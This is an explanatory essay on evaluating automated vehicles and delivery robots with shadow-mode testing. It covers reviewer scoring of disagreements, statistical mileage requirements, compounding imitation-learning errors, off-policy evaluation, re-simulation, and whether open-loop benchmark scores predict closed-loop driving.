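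*Online Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles Using Silent Testing* (Wang, Storms and Winner, 2022) tried the method on two simulated cases and one real one. Its triggers, based on a new index of how critical a situation is, identified critical situations while the car was being driven. Three cases show that the method can work, but they are too few to give a good estimate of what share of dangerous decisions it would catch. Weber and colleagues add that the saved situations may be useful only for testing the software that produced them, because different software would have departed from the driver's path at other moments.

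Engineers don't need the virtual car when they want to test only perception. *Verification and validation*, Wang's project page, describes silent testing of a program that detects lane markings. The markings in each image don't depend on what the program decided about the previous image, so engineers can score the program directly from the real car's position.

### Tesla's shadow mode

Wang and colleagues suggest running their method in customers' cars to collect evidence faster. Tesla had announced a similar plan in October 2016. Chapman (2016) reported in *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* that every new Tesla would have the hardware for full autonomy, and that the software would run in shadow mode to record when it might have avoided or caused an accident. Elon Musk, the chief executive, hoped the company would one day have statistically significant data to show regulators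 that the technology would prevent crashes and save lives. After that, he said, Tesla could "allow it to take action".

In February 2018, Automotive Testing Technology International published extracts from Tesla's letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Tesla wrote that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were testing its technology in shadow mode during ordinary driving. The company compared the results with its existing Autopilot driver-assistance system and with what drivers did. It had no disengagements (failures of autonomous driving that end in a switch to manual control) to report for the 2017 reporting year because it had not tested any car in autonomous mode on California's public roads during that period.

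The letter presents shadow mode mainly as a way to develop the software efficiently. It mentions billions of miles of fleet driving data, but the published extracts don't give the number of those miles that involved a shadow feature, or the number of accidents the software would have avoided or caused. Musk's statistical case would require the accident figures.

Junietz cites calculations that proving an automated car safer than human drivers would take more than 100 million kilometres of testing for severe accidents, and more than 6.6 billion (about 4.1 billion miles) for fatal accidents on German motorways. The calculation for severe accidents assumes that the automated car is twice as safe as human drivers and accepts a 5% chance of error. Even a car that never crashed would have to cover three times the average distance between human drivers' accidents.

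But these calculations are based on real accidents, and a shadow run can only estimate which accidents the software would have caused or prevented. They also assume a constant accident rate, which is hard to reconcile with Tesla's plan to adjust the system using data from the same miles. If an update changes how the software drives, the miles recorded before it are weaker evidence about the new version.

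## Scoring decisions that were never carried out

After a month of running new software in shadow mode, the makers of a delivery robot have a log of what the old software did and what the new software would have done. The log doesn't show which version was right. To find out, they have to decide how large a difference counts as a disagreement, ask people to judge the disagreements, and check some of the moments when the two versions agreed.

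### Setting the margin

A low threshold for flagging disagreements gives reviewers many harmless differences, while a high one misses mistakes. Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) studied this trade-off with Tesla's Autopilot in *Arguing Machines*. While Autopilot steered, a second neural network chose its own steering angle from a forward-facing camera, and a program flagged moments when the two angles differed by more than a threshold. This method predicted 90.4% of the switches out of Autopilot that human annotators had judged challenging.

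The robot's makers can find the smallest useful margin by running a second copy of the old software in shadow mode beside the first. Any differences between the copies come from timing and sensor noise, so the margin should be larger than nearly all of them.

It is better to match decisions that fall close together in time and record the delay between them than to compare commands at each instant. If both versions brake for the same child but the new one brakes 0.3 seconds later, an instant-by-instant comparison would record a large disagreement about whether to brake, even though the delay adds only 45 centimetres of travel at 1.5 m/s.

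The number of decisions available to score depends heavily on the threshold and the route. In *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle*, Betschinske and Peters (2025) ran a simple automatic emergency braking system on drone recordings of real traffic. The system chose partial braking when the time to collision fell below 1.6 seconds and full braking below 0.6 seconds. This produced 210 partial and 40 full braking decisions that the researchers could evaluate. Of these 250 decisions, 169 came from 602 km of driving at intersections and none from 35,961 km on highways.

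### Judging the disagreements

Reviewers can sort most disagreements into four groups.

| Verdict | Example |
|---|---|
| Shadow system wrong | The old software stops for a child, and the new software would have kept going |
| Acting controller wrong | The old software stops for a plastic bag, and the new software would have kept going |
| Both acceptable | The old software waits behind a pedestrian, and the new software would have passed with plenty of room |
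| Unclear | A parked van hides the place where the child was heading |

If both decisions were wrong, the reviewer should record an error for each. This is easier if reviewers score each decision against a standard instead of picking a winner. *WOD-E2E* (2025), which describes a Waymo dataset of difficult driving scenes, takes this approach. Trained raters score each possible path, starting from 10. A path needs at least 6 to count as safe and feasible, so two quite different paths can both pass.

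The results should also include the unclear cases. If reviewers find the new software wrong in 30 of 100 disagreements and can't decide about another 20, it was wrong in between 30% and 50% of the disagreements.

Reviewers also need a shared definition of a justified braking decision. Betschinske and Peters found three in use: the driver would have wanted the car to brake, the situation was dangerous, or a collision would otherwise have happened. Braking for a cyclist who passes 20 centimetres from the robot may be justified under the first two definitions but not the third, which also requires reviewers to estimate the counterfactual outcome.

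Reviewers should not know which decision came from the new software, in case they favour or distrust it. Removing the labels is not enough, because the video shows which decision the robot carried out. The makers can stop the clip at the moment of decision and draw both intended paths in the same style. Stopping the clip also prevents reviewers from judging a decision by its outcome.

After reviewers record a verdict, they should see the rest of the clip and the object the software was reacting to. Betschinske and Peters warn that reviewers may otherwise approve a reaction to a "ghost object", one that doesn't exist, because the scene looks dangerous for some other reason.

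In one experiment, three reviewers with a background in automotive engineering rated each braking decision before seeing an automatic rule's verdict, then rated how far they agreed with that verdict. On a five-point scale, their average distance from the verdict fell from 0.31 to 0.24 after they saw it. They may have noticed something they had missed, or they may have deferred to the rule, so only the first rating is independent evidence.

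All three reviewers gave the same overall rating to 73% of the 204 events in the final comparison. They worked from bird's-eye replays, and Betschinske and Peters suggest that video from the driver's position would improve agreement. The reviewers were also told to flag events in which the recorded outlines of two road users overlapped, which suggested a fault in the data. There were 38 such events, and all three reviewers missed one of them.

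Inconsistent reviewers can distort a system's measured sensitivity (the share of real hazards it reacts to) and specificity (the share of harmless situations it ignores). *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* shows that unreliable expert readings make both figures look lower than they are. It recommends having several experts read the same cases so researchers can measure the unreliability and correct for it.

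### Why the driver is not the truth

When a human is driving, engineers could save the cost of reviewers by treating whatever the driver did as correct. Medical researchers face the same temptation when they compare a new diagnostic test with an established but imperfect one. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out that if researchers assume the established test is perfect, they count every disagreement as the new test's error. Similarly, if a distracted driver fails to brake for a cyclist and the shadow system would have braked, engineers who treat the driver as correct will score the system's decision as a false alarm.

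Drivers' mistakes matter because they make them when safety is at stake. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) cites US government figures that attribute more than 90% of crashes to human error.

The direction of the bias depends on whether the driver and the system make the same mistakes. If they miss different hazards, the system looks worse than it is. It looks better than it is when both miss the same hazard, for example because low sun blinds the driver and the camera, since comparing their decisions doesn't reveal the hazard. Software that learned by imitating human drivers may be especially likely to share their mistakes.

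*The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends the terms "positive agreement" and "negative agreement" when researchers have no true standard. The robot's makers could accurately report that the new software stopped in 90% of the cases where the old software did. They could not call this 90% sensitivity, because the old software may have missed some hazards and stopped for things that weren't hazards.

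A comparison with human drivers needs to specify which ones. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, compares its crash record with that of all drivers in the areas it serves, including drunk and distracted ones. When it studies collision avoidance, it also uses a more demanding benchmark, a driver who is unimpaired and watching the conflict develop. A shadow run provides neither benchmark, because it compares the system only with the person driving that car.

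### Checking the agreements

Reviewing only the disagreements can miss a large share of the errors. Fridman and colleagues showed this with two image-recognition networks and about 50,000 photographs. The networks gave different answers for 23.3% of the images, and these disagreements contained 57.6% of the main network's errors. The other 42.4% were in images where both networks gave the same wrong answer. When the networks agreed, they were wrong about one time in seven.

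The networks shared more errors than chance would explain. One was wrong on 25.2% of the images and the other on 29.0%, so if their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 7.3%, but they gave the same wrong answer on 10.7%. The two networks had similar designs and the same training images. Two versions of a delivery robot's software are likely to have at least as much in common.

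In discrepancy analysis, medical researchers retest only the patients on whom two tests disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against this method because it gives biased estimates.

A purely random sample of the agreements would be almost entirely uneventful driving. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles* describes a sampling scheme that avoids this problem by weighting safety-critical moments differently from everyday ones. The researchers used it to draw about 300,000 short segments from a database of 33 million miles of human driving.

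Suppose the robot's log contains a million clips in which the two versions agreed, and a person was close to the robot's path in 10,000 of them. The makers review 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the rest. They find five shared errors in the first sample, which suggests about 50 among all 10,000 clips. They find none in the second, but that is still compatible with an error rate of 0.3%, or nearly 3,000 errors among the other 990,000 clips. Reviewing difficult clips finds errors faster, but it can't rule out many errors in ordinary ones.

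### Why most braking decisions may be false alarms

Real hazards are so rare that even a sensitive system can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a car meets one real hazard per 100,000 miles and its shadow software detects 95% of them. The software also makes one false braking decision per 2,000 miles. In a million miles, it makes 9.5 justified braking decisions on average and 500 false ones, so the share that are justified is

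- 9.5 / (9.5 + 500) ≈ 1.9%

If two reviewers each spend ten minutes on every decision, reviewing a million miles takes them about 170 hours, or 18 hours per justified decision. Small reviewing errors also have a large effect. Wrongly approving 1% of the false alarms adds five to the count of justified decisions and raises their apparent share from 1.9% to 2.8%.

The makers can reduce false alarms by setting a higher confidence threshold for braking, but the software will then miss more hazards. The table shows how this trade-off might look over a million miles with ten real hazards. The first row is the example above, and the other two are invented.

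| Threshold for braking | Hazards detected | Hazards missed | False alarms | Share justified | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.5 | 0.5 | 500 | 1.9% | 170 hours |
| Medium | 9 | 1 | 100 | 8.3% | 36 hours |
| High | 8 | 2 | 20 | 28.6% | 9 hours |

The best threshold for a shadow run may not be the best one for the road, where a false alarm could cause a rear-end collision instead of just wasting reviewers' time. If the software calculates a risk score before deciding, engineers can log every moment when the score exceeds a low threshold and have reviewers judge those moments once. They can then calculate how the software would have performed at any higher threshold, without further driving.

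*Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes emergency braking software from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto that achieved a far better ratio of justified to false braking decisions than the example above. The software ran in shadow mode for its first 10 million km. Experts reviewed every braking decision, with an independent second check, and found more than 100 justified decisions for each false one. To match that ratio, the software in the example above could make only about one false braking decision per 10 million miles.

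Part of the gap may come from how "justified" is defined. Annotators differ in their tolerance for risk, and Wang and colleagues found the labels ambiguous near the point where the software should brake. A looser definition would raise the ratio even if the software stayed the same. The ratio also leaves out hazards that the software did not brake for, so a system that braked only for the most obvious dangers could score very well.

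### How many miles are enough

The equation that gave an upper limit of 0.3% for a thousand simulated passes also works for distance. If a system drives *n* miles without a particular kind of failure, the equation becomes (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, where *p* is now a rate per mile. For small *p*, this gives

- *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

Kalra and Paddock applied the exact version to the US death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. They found that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

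The required mileage is lower for more frequent events. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) reproduces the corresponding figures of 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes.

These are minimum distances, because they assume that nothing goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock calculated that researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate a death rate to within 20%, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving at the 2013 death rate.

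Good evidence from before the road tests can reduce the minimum mileage. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses a Bayesian method to combine prior confidence in a system with its record on the road. In one example, this reduced the miles required without a death from 275 million to 69 million. The reduction depends on sound reasons for the prior confidence, and it can disappear if deaths occur.

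A large fleet of customers' cars could cover these distances quickly. After the shadow run, Li Auto let the system apply the brakes, and hundreds of thousands of its cars drove more than a billion km (about 620 million miles) within six months. At that pace, a fleet running software in shadow mode would cover 275 million miles in less than three months.

Miles logged in shadow mode cannot show that the software's death rate is low, because the software is not driving. In a shadow run, the 3/*n* rule works only for events that engineers can count without letting the system act, such as false braking decisions or failures to detect a pedestrian.

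If reviewers find no false emergency stops in 30,000 miles of shadow driving, the true rate is probably below one per 10,000 miles. The same limit applies to crashes caused by false stops, since each crash would need a stop. It doesn't apply to crashes in situations the software would have created itself, perhaps by edging into a junction where the real driver waited, because the shadow run never reached those situations.

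Engineers can also use the rule to estimate how many miles it would take to verify the 95% sensitivity in the braking example. Even if the software detected every hazard, it would have to encounter 59 of them before engineers could be 95% confident that its sensitivity was at least 95%. At one hazard per 100,000 miles, that would take about 5.9 million miles. Reviewers would also need a way to find hazards that neither the driver nor the software reacted to.

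Accident rates can be measured only for a system that is in control. Wang and colleagues report that once the new braking system was active, Li Auto's cars drove 35% further per accident than cars with the company's older, rule-based braking. Waymo has a more detailed record, covering 271.3 million miles driven without a human at the wheel through June 2026. In September 2026, the company reported that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 180 injury crashes instead of about 1,020.

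Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that US regulators require and published the data. It adjusted the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most and for injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It could not adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. Feng Guo of Virginia Tech warns that early deployments of automated vehicles can make them look safer than they are, because companies choose to start in safer environments.

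Even this record is too short for a reliable comparison of death rates. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, and a system twice as safe would have had one or two. Chance could easily hide a difference that small, and Waymo states that it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on fatal crashes.

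## Estimating what would have happened if the system had acted

A shadow log contains no accidents caused by the shadow system, but engineers can try to estimate how many it would have caused. Suppose a delivery robot comes to a stack of crates that blocks most of the pavement. Its current software waits until a shopkeeper moves the crates, while the shadow software would have driven through the gap beside the kerb. The log shows what happened after the robot waited, but not what would have happened if it had entered the gap.

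Each further decision increases the number of possible paths missing from the log. If the robot has two options at each of ten decisions, it can take 1,024 paths, and the log records one of them. Engineers can calculate the first moments of an unrecorded path with simple physics, as the Darmstadt method does for its virtual car. After that, they have to estimate the outcome from other occasions when a robot did enter such a gap, or from a simulation.

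### How errors compound

A system that makes few errors in shadow mode may make many more once it is in control, because one error can put it in a situation that it handles badly. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for systems that learn to copy an expert. Write *ε* for the share of decisions on which the copy departs from the expert, averaged over the situations that the expert gets into, and *T* for the number of decisions in a run. When the copy is in control,

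- expected number of errors ≤ *εT*²

If the error rate *ε* is 0.001 and the number of decisions *T* is 100, the limit is 10 errors per run. Multiplying the two would give 0.1.

The limit of 10 is reachable. Suppose the copy departs from the expert only on the first decision of a run. An average error rate of 0.1% over 100 decisions then means a 10% chance of an error on the first. If that error takes the robot somewhere its training never covered, it may get all 100 decisions wrong, which gives an average of 10 wrong decisions per run. If the errors are spread evenly over the run instead, and the robot still never recovers from the first, the average is about 4.9.

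A shadow run measures *ε*, the system's error rate in situations that arise under the acting controller. An error rate of 0.1% in the log is therefore compatible with up to 10 errors per 100 decisions once the system is in control, or up to 10 errors in ten seconds at ten decisions per second.

Corrective training can reduce the growth. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The copy first learns from the expert's own runs. Then it takes control, the expert labels the right action in each situation the copy gets into, and the copy trains again on all the data so far. Repeating this teaches the copy how to recover from its own mistakes. The limit becomes

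- expected number of errors ≤ *uTε*

where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With *u* = 1 and the same *ε* and *T*, the limit is 0.1 errors. A robot that has drifted towards the kerb can steer back, so *u* is small. A robot that has fallen off the kerb can't, and if *u* is as large as *T*, the advantage disappears.

The *ε* in this second formula is the error rate in situations the copy itself gets into. A shadow run can't measure that rate, so even a system with corrective training has to take control, in a simulator or on the street, before engineers can apply the better limit.

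Later research has both raised and lowered the estimate. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that without corrective training, errors need only grow in proportion to the length of the run, *T*, if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the copy can match it exactly. The copy must also use the same set of rules throughout the run and be trained with logarithmic loss, which penalizes it heavily for giving the expert's action a low probability. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not widen the gap between copy and expert.

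Robots with continuous controls, such as steering and braking, can do much worse. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, point out that a copy can't match a continuous action exactly, so the earlier guarantees don't carry over. They constructed systems in which disturbances die out and the expert is smooth and predictable, yet a smooth, predictable copy makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the run. A shadow log that counts steering angles within a degree of each other as agreeing could hide such errors completely.

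Some designs avoid this exponential growth by committing to several actions at a time (action chunking) or by training on data that vary enough around the expert's usual path. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) traces part of chunking's benefit to predicting actions from earlier states, which reduces the compounding of errors even when the robot chooses one action at a time. Two systems with the same error rate in shadow mode could therefore perform very differently in control, so no fixed multiplier converts the shadow-mode rate into the rate in control.

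### Reweighting the log

If the old software sometimes does what the new software would have done, engineers can learn from those occasions. Off-policy evaluation uses records of one controller to estimate how another would perform. Its basic method, importance weighting, gives more weight to runs that the new controller would have made more often. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, set out the formula, which for *n* recorded runs is

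- estimate = (1/*n*) × Σ *w* × *R*
- *w* = the product, over all decisions in the run, of π_new(*a* | *s*) / π_old(*a* | *s*)

Here *R* is the result of a run, such as 1 for an emergency stop and 0 otherwise, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that a controller takes action *a* in situation *s*.

Suppose the robot has met a blocked pavement 1,000 times. The old software chose at random, waiting 80% of the time and entering the gap 20% of the time. The new software would reverse those proportions.

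| Action | Times taken | Emergency stops | Weight | Weighted stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 800 | 8 | 20% / 80% = 0.25 | 2 |
| Enter the gap | 200 | 10 | 80% / 20% = 4 | 40 |

The old software made 18 emergency stops per 1,000 blocked pavements, and the estimate for the new software is 42. This estimate did not require the new software to drive the robot, but it is less precise because the records are weighted. The 1,000 weighted records are equivalent to only about 308 ordinary ones by a standard measure called effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares.

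The method works only if the old software sometimes takes every action that the new software might take, a requirement statisticians call overlap. If the old software always waited, π_old would be zero for entering the gap, and the log would contain no examples of entering to reweight. Most driving software comes close to this case because it generally makes the same decision when given the same inputs. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026), which concerns software that ranks items for users, reports that all existing estimators fail drastically when the old software has no randomness.

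*Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) partly addresses the problem by borrowing data from other places, such as other countries or hospitals, where the controllers acted differently. The robot's makers could use logs from a city where their software does enter gaps, if that city's pavements and pedestrians are similar enough.

Engineers could also make the old controller vary its decisions on purpose. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) proves that choosing uniformly at random is the best protection when nobody knows which controller the log will later be used to evaluate. But random choice makes the old controller take actions that nobody wants. A robot can safely choose at random which side of a bench to pass, but not whether to brake for a child, so importance weighting is least useful for the decisions that matter most for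 safety.

When the acting controller is a human driver, engineers also have to use the log to estimate how likely the driver was to take each action, and they may not know what the driver was responding to. For example, a driver might enter a narrow gap only when someone waves the car through, and the log might not include the wave. The recorded gaps would then be safer than the ones the new software would enter, and reweighting wouldn't correct for the difference.

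Even with overlap, the estimate can depend on a small fraction of the runs when runs are long. Suppose the new software always chooses the same action in a given situation, and the old software chooses that action with a probability of 95% at each of 50 decisions. The probability that the two agree throughout a run is 0.95^50, or 7.7%. All other runs get a weight of zero, so only about 77 of 1,000 runs contribute to the estimate, each with a weight of about 13.

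With 100 decisions, only about six of the 1,000 runs count, each with a weight of 169. The estimated accident rate would be 17% if one of those six had an accident and zero if none did. Jiang and Li warn that this instability can easily grow exponentially with the length of the run. One refinement is to weight each event only by the decisions that came before it. An event at the tenth decision then needs only ten matches, which 60% of runs have, but the estimate becomes unstable again for later events.

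### Adding a model

Engineers can instead use the log to build a model of what follows each action, then calculate how the new software would perform in that model. Model-based estimates are steadier because every record contributes to the model, and they can cover actions that the old software rarely took. But if the model is wrong, the estimate is wrong too, and Jiang and Li note that the size of the error is generally hard to determine from the data.

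A doubly robust estimate combines the two methods. For a single decision, it is the average over all records of

- the model's prediction for the new software + *w* × (the actual result − the model's prediction for the action taken)

Suppose the model correctly predicts emergency stops after 1% of waits but predicts 3% for gaps, when the log shows 5%. The model alone would predict a rate of 2.6% for the new software (20% of 1% plus 80% of 3%). The log contains 10 stops in gaps, four more than the model predicted. Each of those four has a weight of 4, so they add 16 stops per 1,000, or 1.6 percentage points. This raises the estimate to 4.2%, the same as the estimate from importance weighting.

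The method is called doubly robust because, with enough data, the estimate is right if either the model or the probabilities are right. Jiang and Li extended it to sequences of decisions by applying the correction at each step. When the model is good, the corrections are small, so the estimate fluctuates less than it would with importance weighting alone. Chance events in the world can still make the estimate unstable over long runs, even with a perfect model of average results.

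The doubly robust method still needs overlap. If the old software never enters gaps, the four extra stops can't be inferred from the log, and the estimate for gaps depends entirely on the model's predictions. The estimate may also be biased in favour of the new software if the makers tuned that software on the same log, so they should set aside part of the shadow run for evaluation before tuning.

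No method is reliably the best. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 methods in thousands of experiments across eight simulated environments, where each estimate could be checked by running the new controller 10,000 times. The most successful of its recommended methods, a hybrid of weighting and modelling, came within 10% of the best performer in only 30% of conditions. The best pure weighting method did so in 4.7%. Every kind of method was less accurate when runs were long or the two controllers differed greatly.

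The makers can check some of these warning signs before they trust an estimate. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026), a benchmark of software that allocates a limited number of items, found that accuracy depended on overlap, which engineers can measure without knowing the true answer. Effective sample size helped identify which logs were risky to use, but it was little help in deciding which of several candidate programs to trust on a single log, where it pointed in the right direction only 58% of the time. The makers of the delivery robot face this second task, because they have one log and a few versions of the software.

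### Re-running the log in a simulator

Re-simulation is the usual approach for vehicles. Engineers rebuild a recorded scene, put a simulated vehicle in it and let the new software drive. Because the scene starts from a real event, they don't need to invent traffic, but the outcome depends on how the simulator moves the other road users.

The simplest way to simulate other road users is to replay their recorded movements. *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark of recorded driving, does this. The software under test receives a real scene and plans the next four seconds of driving. A simulated car follows the plan, with its position updated ten times a second, while every other road user follows its recorded path. Because the software plans only once, NAVSIM doesn't have to generate camera images from places the real car never went, but the software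 also can't correct its plan as the scene changes.

Replay is accurate as long as the simulated vehicle stays close to the real one's path. If it brakes where the real car kept going, the replayed car behind doesn't react and drives into it, as in the Darmstadt example. Replay can also miss collisions, because when the simulated car cuts in front of another, the other driver doesn't brake or swerve and so can't cause a further crash by doing so.

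Reactive re-simulation replaces the recorded road users with simulated ones that respond to the traffic around them. *MIXSIM* (Suo, Wong and colleagues) infers from the log which route each driver was following, such as continuing straight or taking the next exit. A network trained on real traffic then drives each simulated car along its route, braking and steering in response to other cars. Engineers can also change the routes to test what would have happened if another car had turned across the vehicle's path.

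Suo and colleagues tested how closely their simulated traffic reproduced recorded urban scenes. After six seconds, simulated cars were about 5 metres from where the real ones had been, compared with more than 14 metres for a simpler method that used hand-written rules. Nearly all of the error was along the direction of travel, so the cars were roughly in the right lane but ahead of or behind their real positions. Some drift is expected because the researchers aim to preserve drivers' intentions, not their exact positions. But at 10 m/s, a 5-metre error changes when a car reaches a junction by half a second, which can be the difference between a near miss and a crash.

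Re-simulation therefore brings back some of the problems shadow mode was meant to avoid, because the vehicle's physics, the other road users' reactions and any newly generated camera images all come from models. Each could be wrong or could reveal that the scene is artificial. The makers can test for some of these errors by first running the simulation with the old software in control. If the simulated vehicle doesn't end up roughly where the real one did, with roughly the same number of emergency stops, they have little reason to trust the simulation of the new software. Passing this check is only modest evidence that the new software's simulation is accurate, because the old software keeps the simulation close to recorded events and the new software may not.

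### Do open-loop scores predict driving?

Researchers can test this by checking whether systems that do well in open-loop evaluation also do well when they are in control. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, a Bosch study, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for driving planners, the programs that choose a car's path. The closed-loop results came from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator. A planner's score on each route is the percentage of the route it completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for each offence. A car that finishes the route but hits another vehicle (0.6) and runs a red light (0.7) scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

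The traditional open-loop measure is trajectory error, the distance between the planned path and the path the human driver took. If planners with smaller errors reliably drove better, the rank correlation between trajectory error and driving score would be close to −1. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 across seven planners, which is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.43), but recalculating it from the seven pairs of figures in their paper gives about −0.14, also not significant. UniAD had the smallest trajectory error of the seven and the second-worst driving score.

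A sample of seven can't establish that trajectory error is useless. Even taking −0.36 at face value, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.5. Earlier research gives a stronger reason to doubt the metric. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small network using only the car's own speed and acceleration matched the best planners on trajectory error in a popular dataset. According to Guo and colleagues, about 75% of that dataset is simple straight driving. Software that ignores its cameras could score just as well in a shadow run on quiet streets.

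NAVSIM's own score was a much better guide. It combines five measures, each between 0 and 1:

- score = *NC* × *DAC* × (5 × *TTC* + 5 × *EP* + 2 × *C*) / 12

The whole score is zero if the car causes a serious collision (*NC* = 0) or leaves the drivable area (*DAC* = 0). The other terms reward keeping a safe time to collision, making progress and driving comfortably. Across eight planners, the correlation between this score and the Bench2Drive score was 0.90 (*p* = 0.002).

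| Planner | NAVSIM score | Rank | Bench2Drive score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 1 | 83.0 | 2 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 2 | 89.2 | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 3 | 66.8 | 5 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 4 | 76.2 | 3 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 5 | 73.9 | 4 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 6 | 61.7 | 6 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 7 | 60.0 | 7 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 8 | 45.8 | 8 |

The two benchmarks match on the three weakest planners but differ on the order of the five strongest. SafeDrive had the best results of the eight for collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, but it fell from third to fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues say it was too cautious and was penalized for driving slowly. That explanation is doubtful because, by their own account, the scoring rules for these eight planners count slow driving separately and relax the time limit.

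Progress does seem to matter, however. The progress measure alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the driving score, compared with 0.45 for the collision measure. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so that measure barely distinguished them. Wang and colleagues suggest that small delays accumulate. A planner that is slightly slow for four seconds loses almost no points on NAVSIM, but on a longer route it may miss a green light and eventually run out of time. Reviewers who look only for dangerous decisions in a shadow log would miss this kind of failure.

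The correlation of 0.90 is also based on only eight planners, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as about 0.5. Repeating the same closed-loop test can change a planner's score by about 5 points, which is more than the gap between VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt. The planners also differ in their sensors, training data and network designs, any of which could affect both scores.

Both sides of the comparison involve simulation too. NAVSIM starts from real sensor data but scores four seconds of simulated driving, and Bench2Drive runs entirely in an artificial world. The study therefore tests whether a short simulation built on real recordings predicts a longer one built without them, not whether either predicts driving on a real road. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) list real-world closed-loop testing as a separate kind of evaluation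 and conclude that trajectory error alone provides limited evidence of safe driving.

Comparing versions of the same software may be easier than comparing planners from different teams. Wang and colleagues cite research at Waymo in which, within one family of designs, closed-loop failures fell predictably as open-loop error fell. The relationship did not hold between families. The result within one family is encouraging for a company that uses shadow mode to check whether its latest version has improved.

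Research on simulated robot arms suggests that error measured against recorded demonstrations can be a poor guide to how well a system performs when it acts. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, trained networks to copy demonstrations of tasks such as moving blocks, and tested them throughout training. On new demonstrations, the networks' error by the usual training measure fell to a minimum and then rose, while their success at the tasks kept improving. The version with the lowest error was substantially worse at the tasks than the last version. The distance between the network's actions and the demonstrator's was a better guide, but it levelled off while success continued to rise.

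The robot's makers can find out which pattern applies to their software by testing several versions both ways and comparing the rankings. Wang and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison as new systems appear, since a measure that separates today's versions may not separate later ones that all score close to the maximum.

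## What a shadow run misses about people's reactions

Re-simulation needs a model of how people would respond to the new software. A shadow run can't supply the data for that model, because the people around the delivery robot react only to what it does under the old software. If the new software would have edged into a crowd at a crossing, the log contains that command but not whether the crowd would have parted, stood still or pushed past.

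### Pedestrians and drivers

Human drivers seem to cut in closer ahead of driverless cars than ahead of other cars. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, searched 25,906 nine-second recordings from Waymo's cars for moments when a human driver changed lanes just ahead of another vehicle. They found 706 cut-ins ahead of a Waymo car and 3,172 ahead of human-driven vehicles nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of the Waymo cars and 9.57 metres ahead of the others. When they compared only vehicles travelling at similar speeds, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres. A company that shadow-tested its software while humans drove might therefore record longer gaps than its driverless cars would encounter after release.

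The shorter gaps were not clearly more dangerous. Gaps under 5 metres were rarer ahead of the Waymo cars (9.1% against 14.4%), and the gap was not closing in 91% of the cut-ins ahead of them. The cause of the shorter gaps is uncertain. Drivers may expect a driverless car to give way, or Waymo's cars may leave more room in front, which makes it easier to cut in. The recordings date from 2021 or earlier, and drivers may behave differently now that they meet driverless taxis more often.

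Evidence on how pedestrians react to driverless vehicles is mixed. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) cites a 2020 study that found no discernible difference in how people behaved around driverless and human-driven vehicles. It also cites a 2016 study in which most pedestrians stepped out without hesitation in front of a car that appeared to have no driver, but took more care when the car drove aggressively. A shadow run in an identical vehicle will record any reaction to how the vehicle looks, but it will miss any reaction to how the new software drives, because that software isn't in control.

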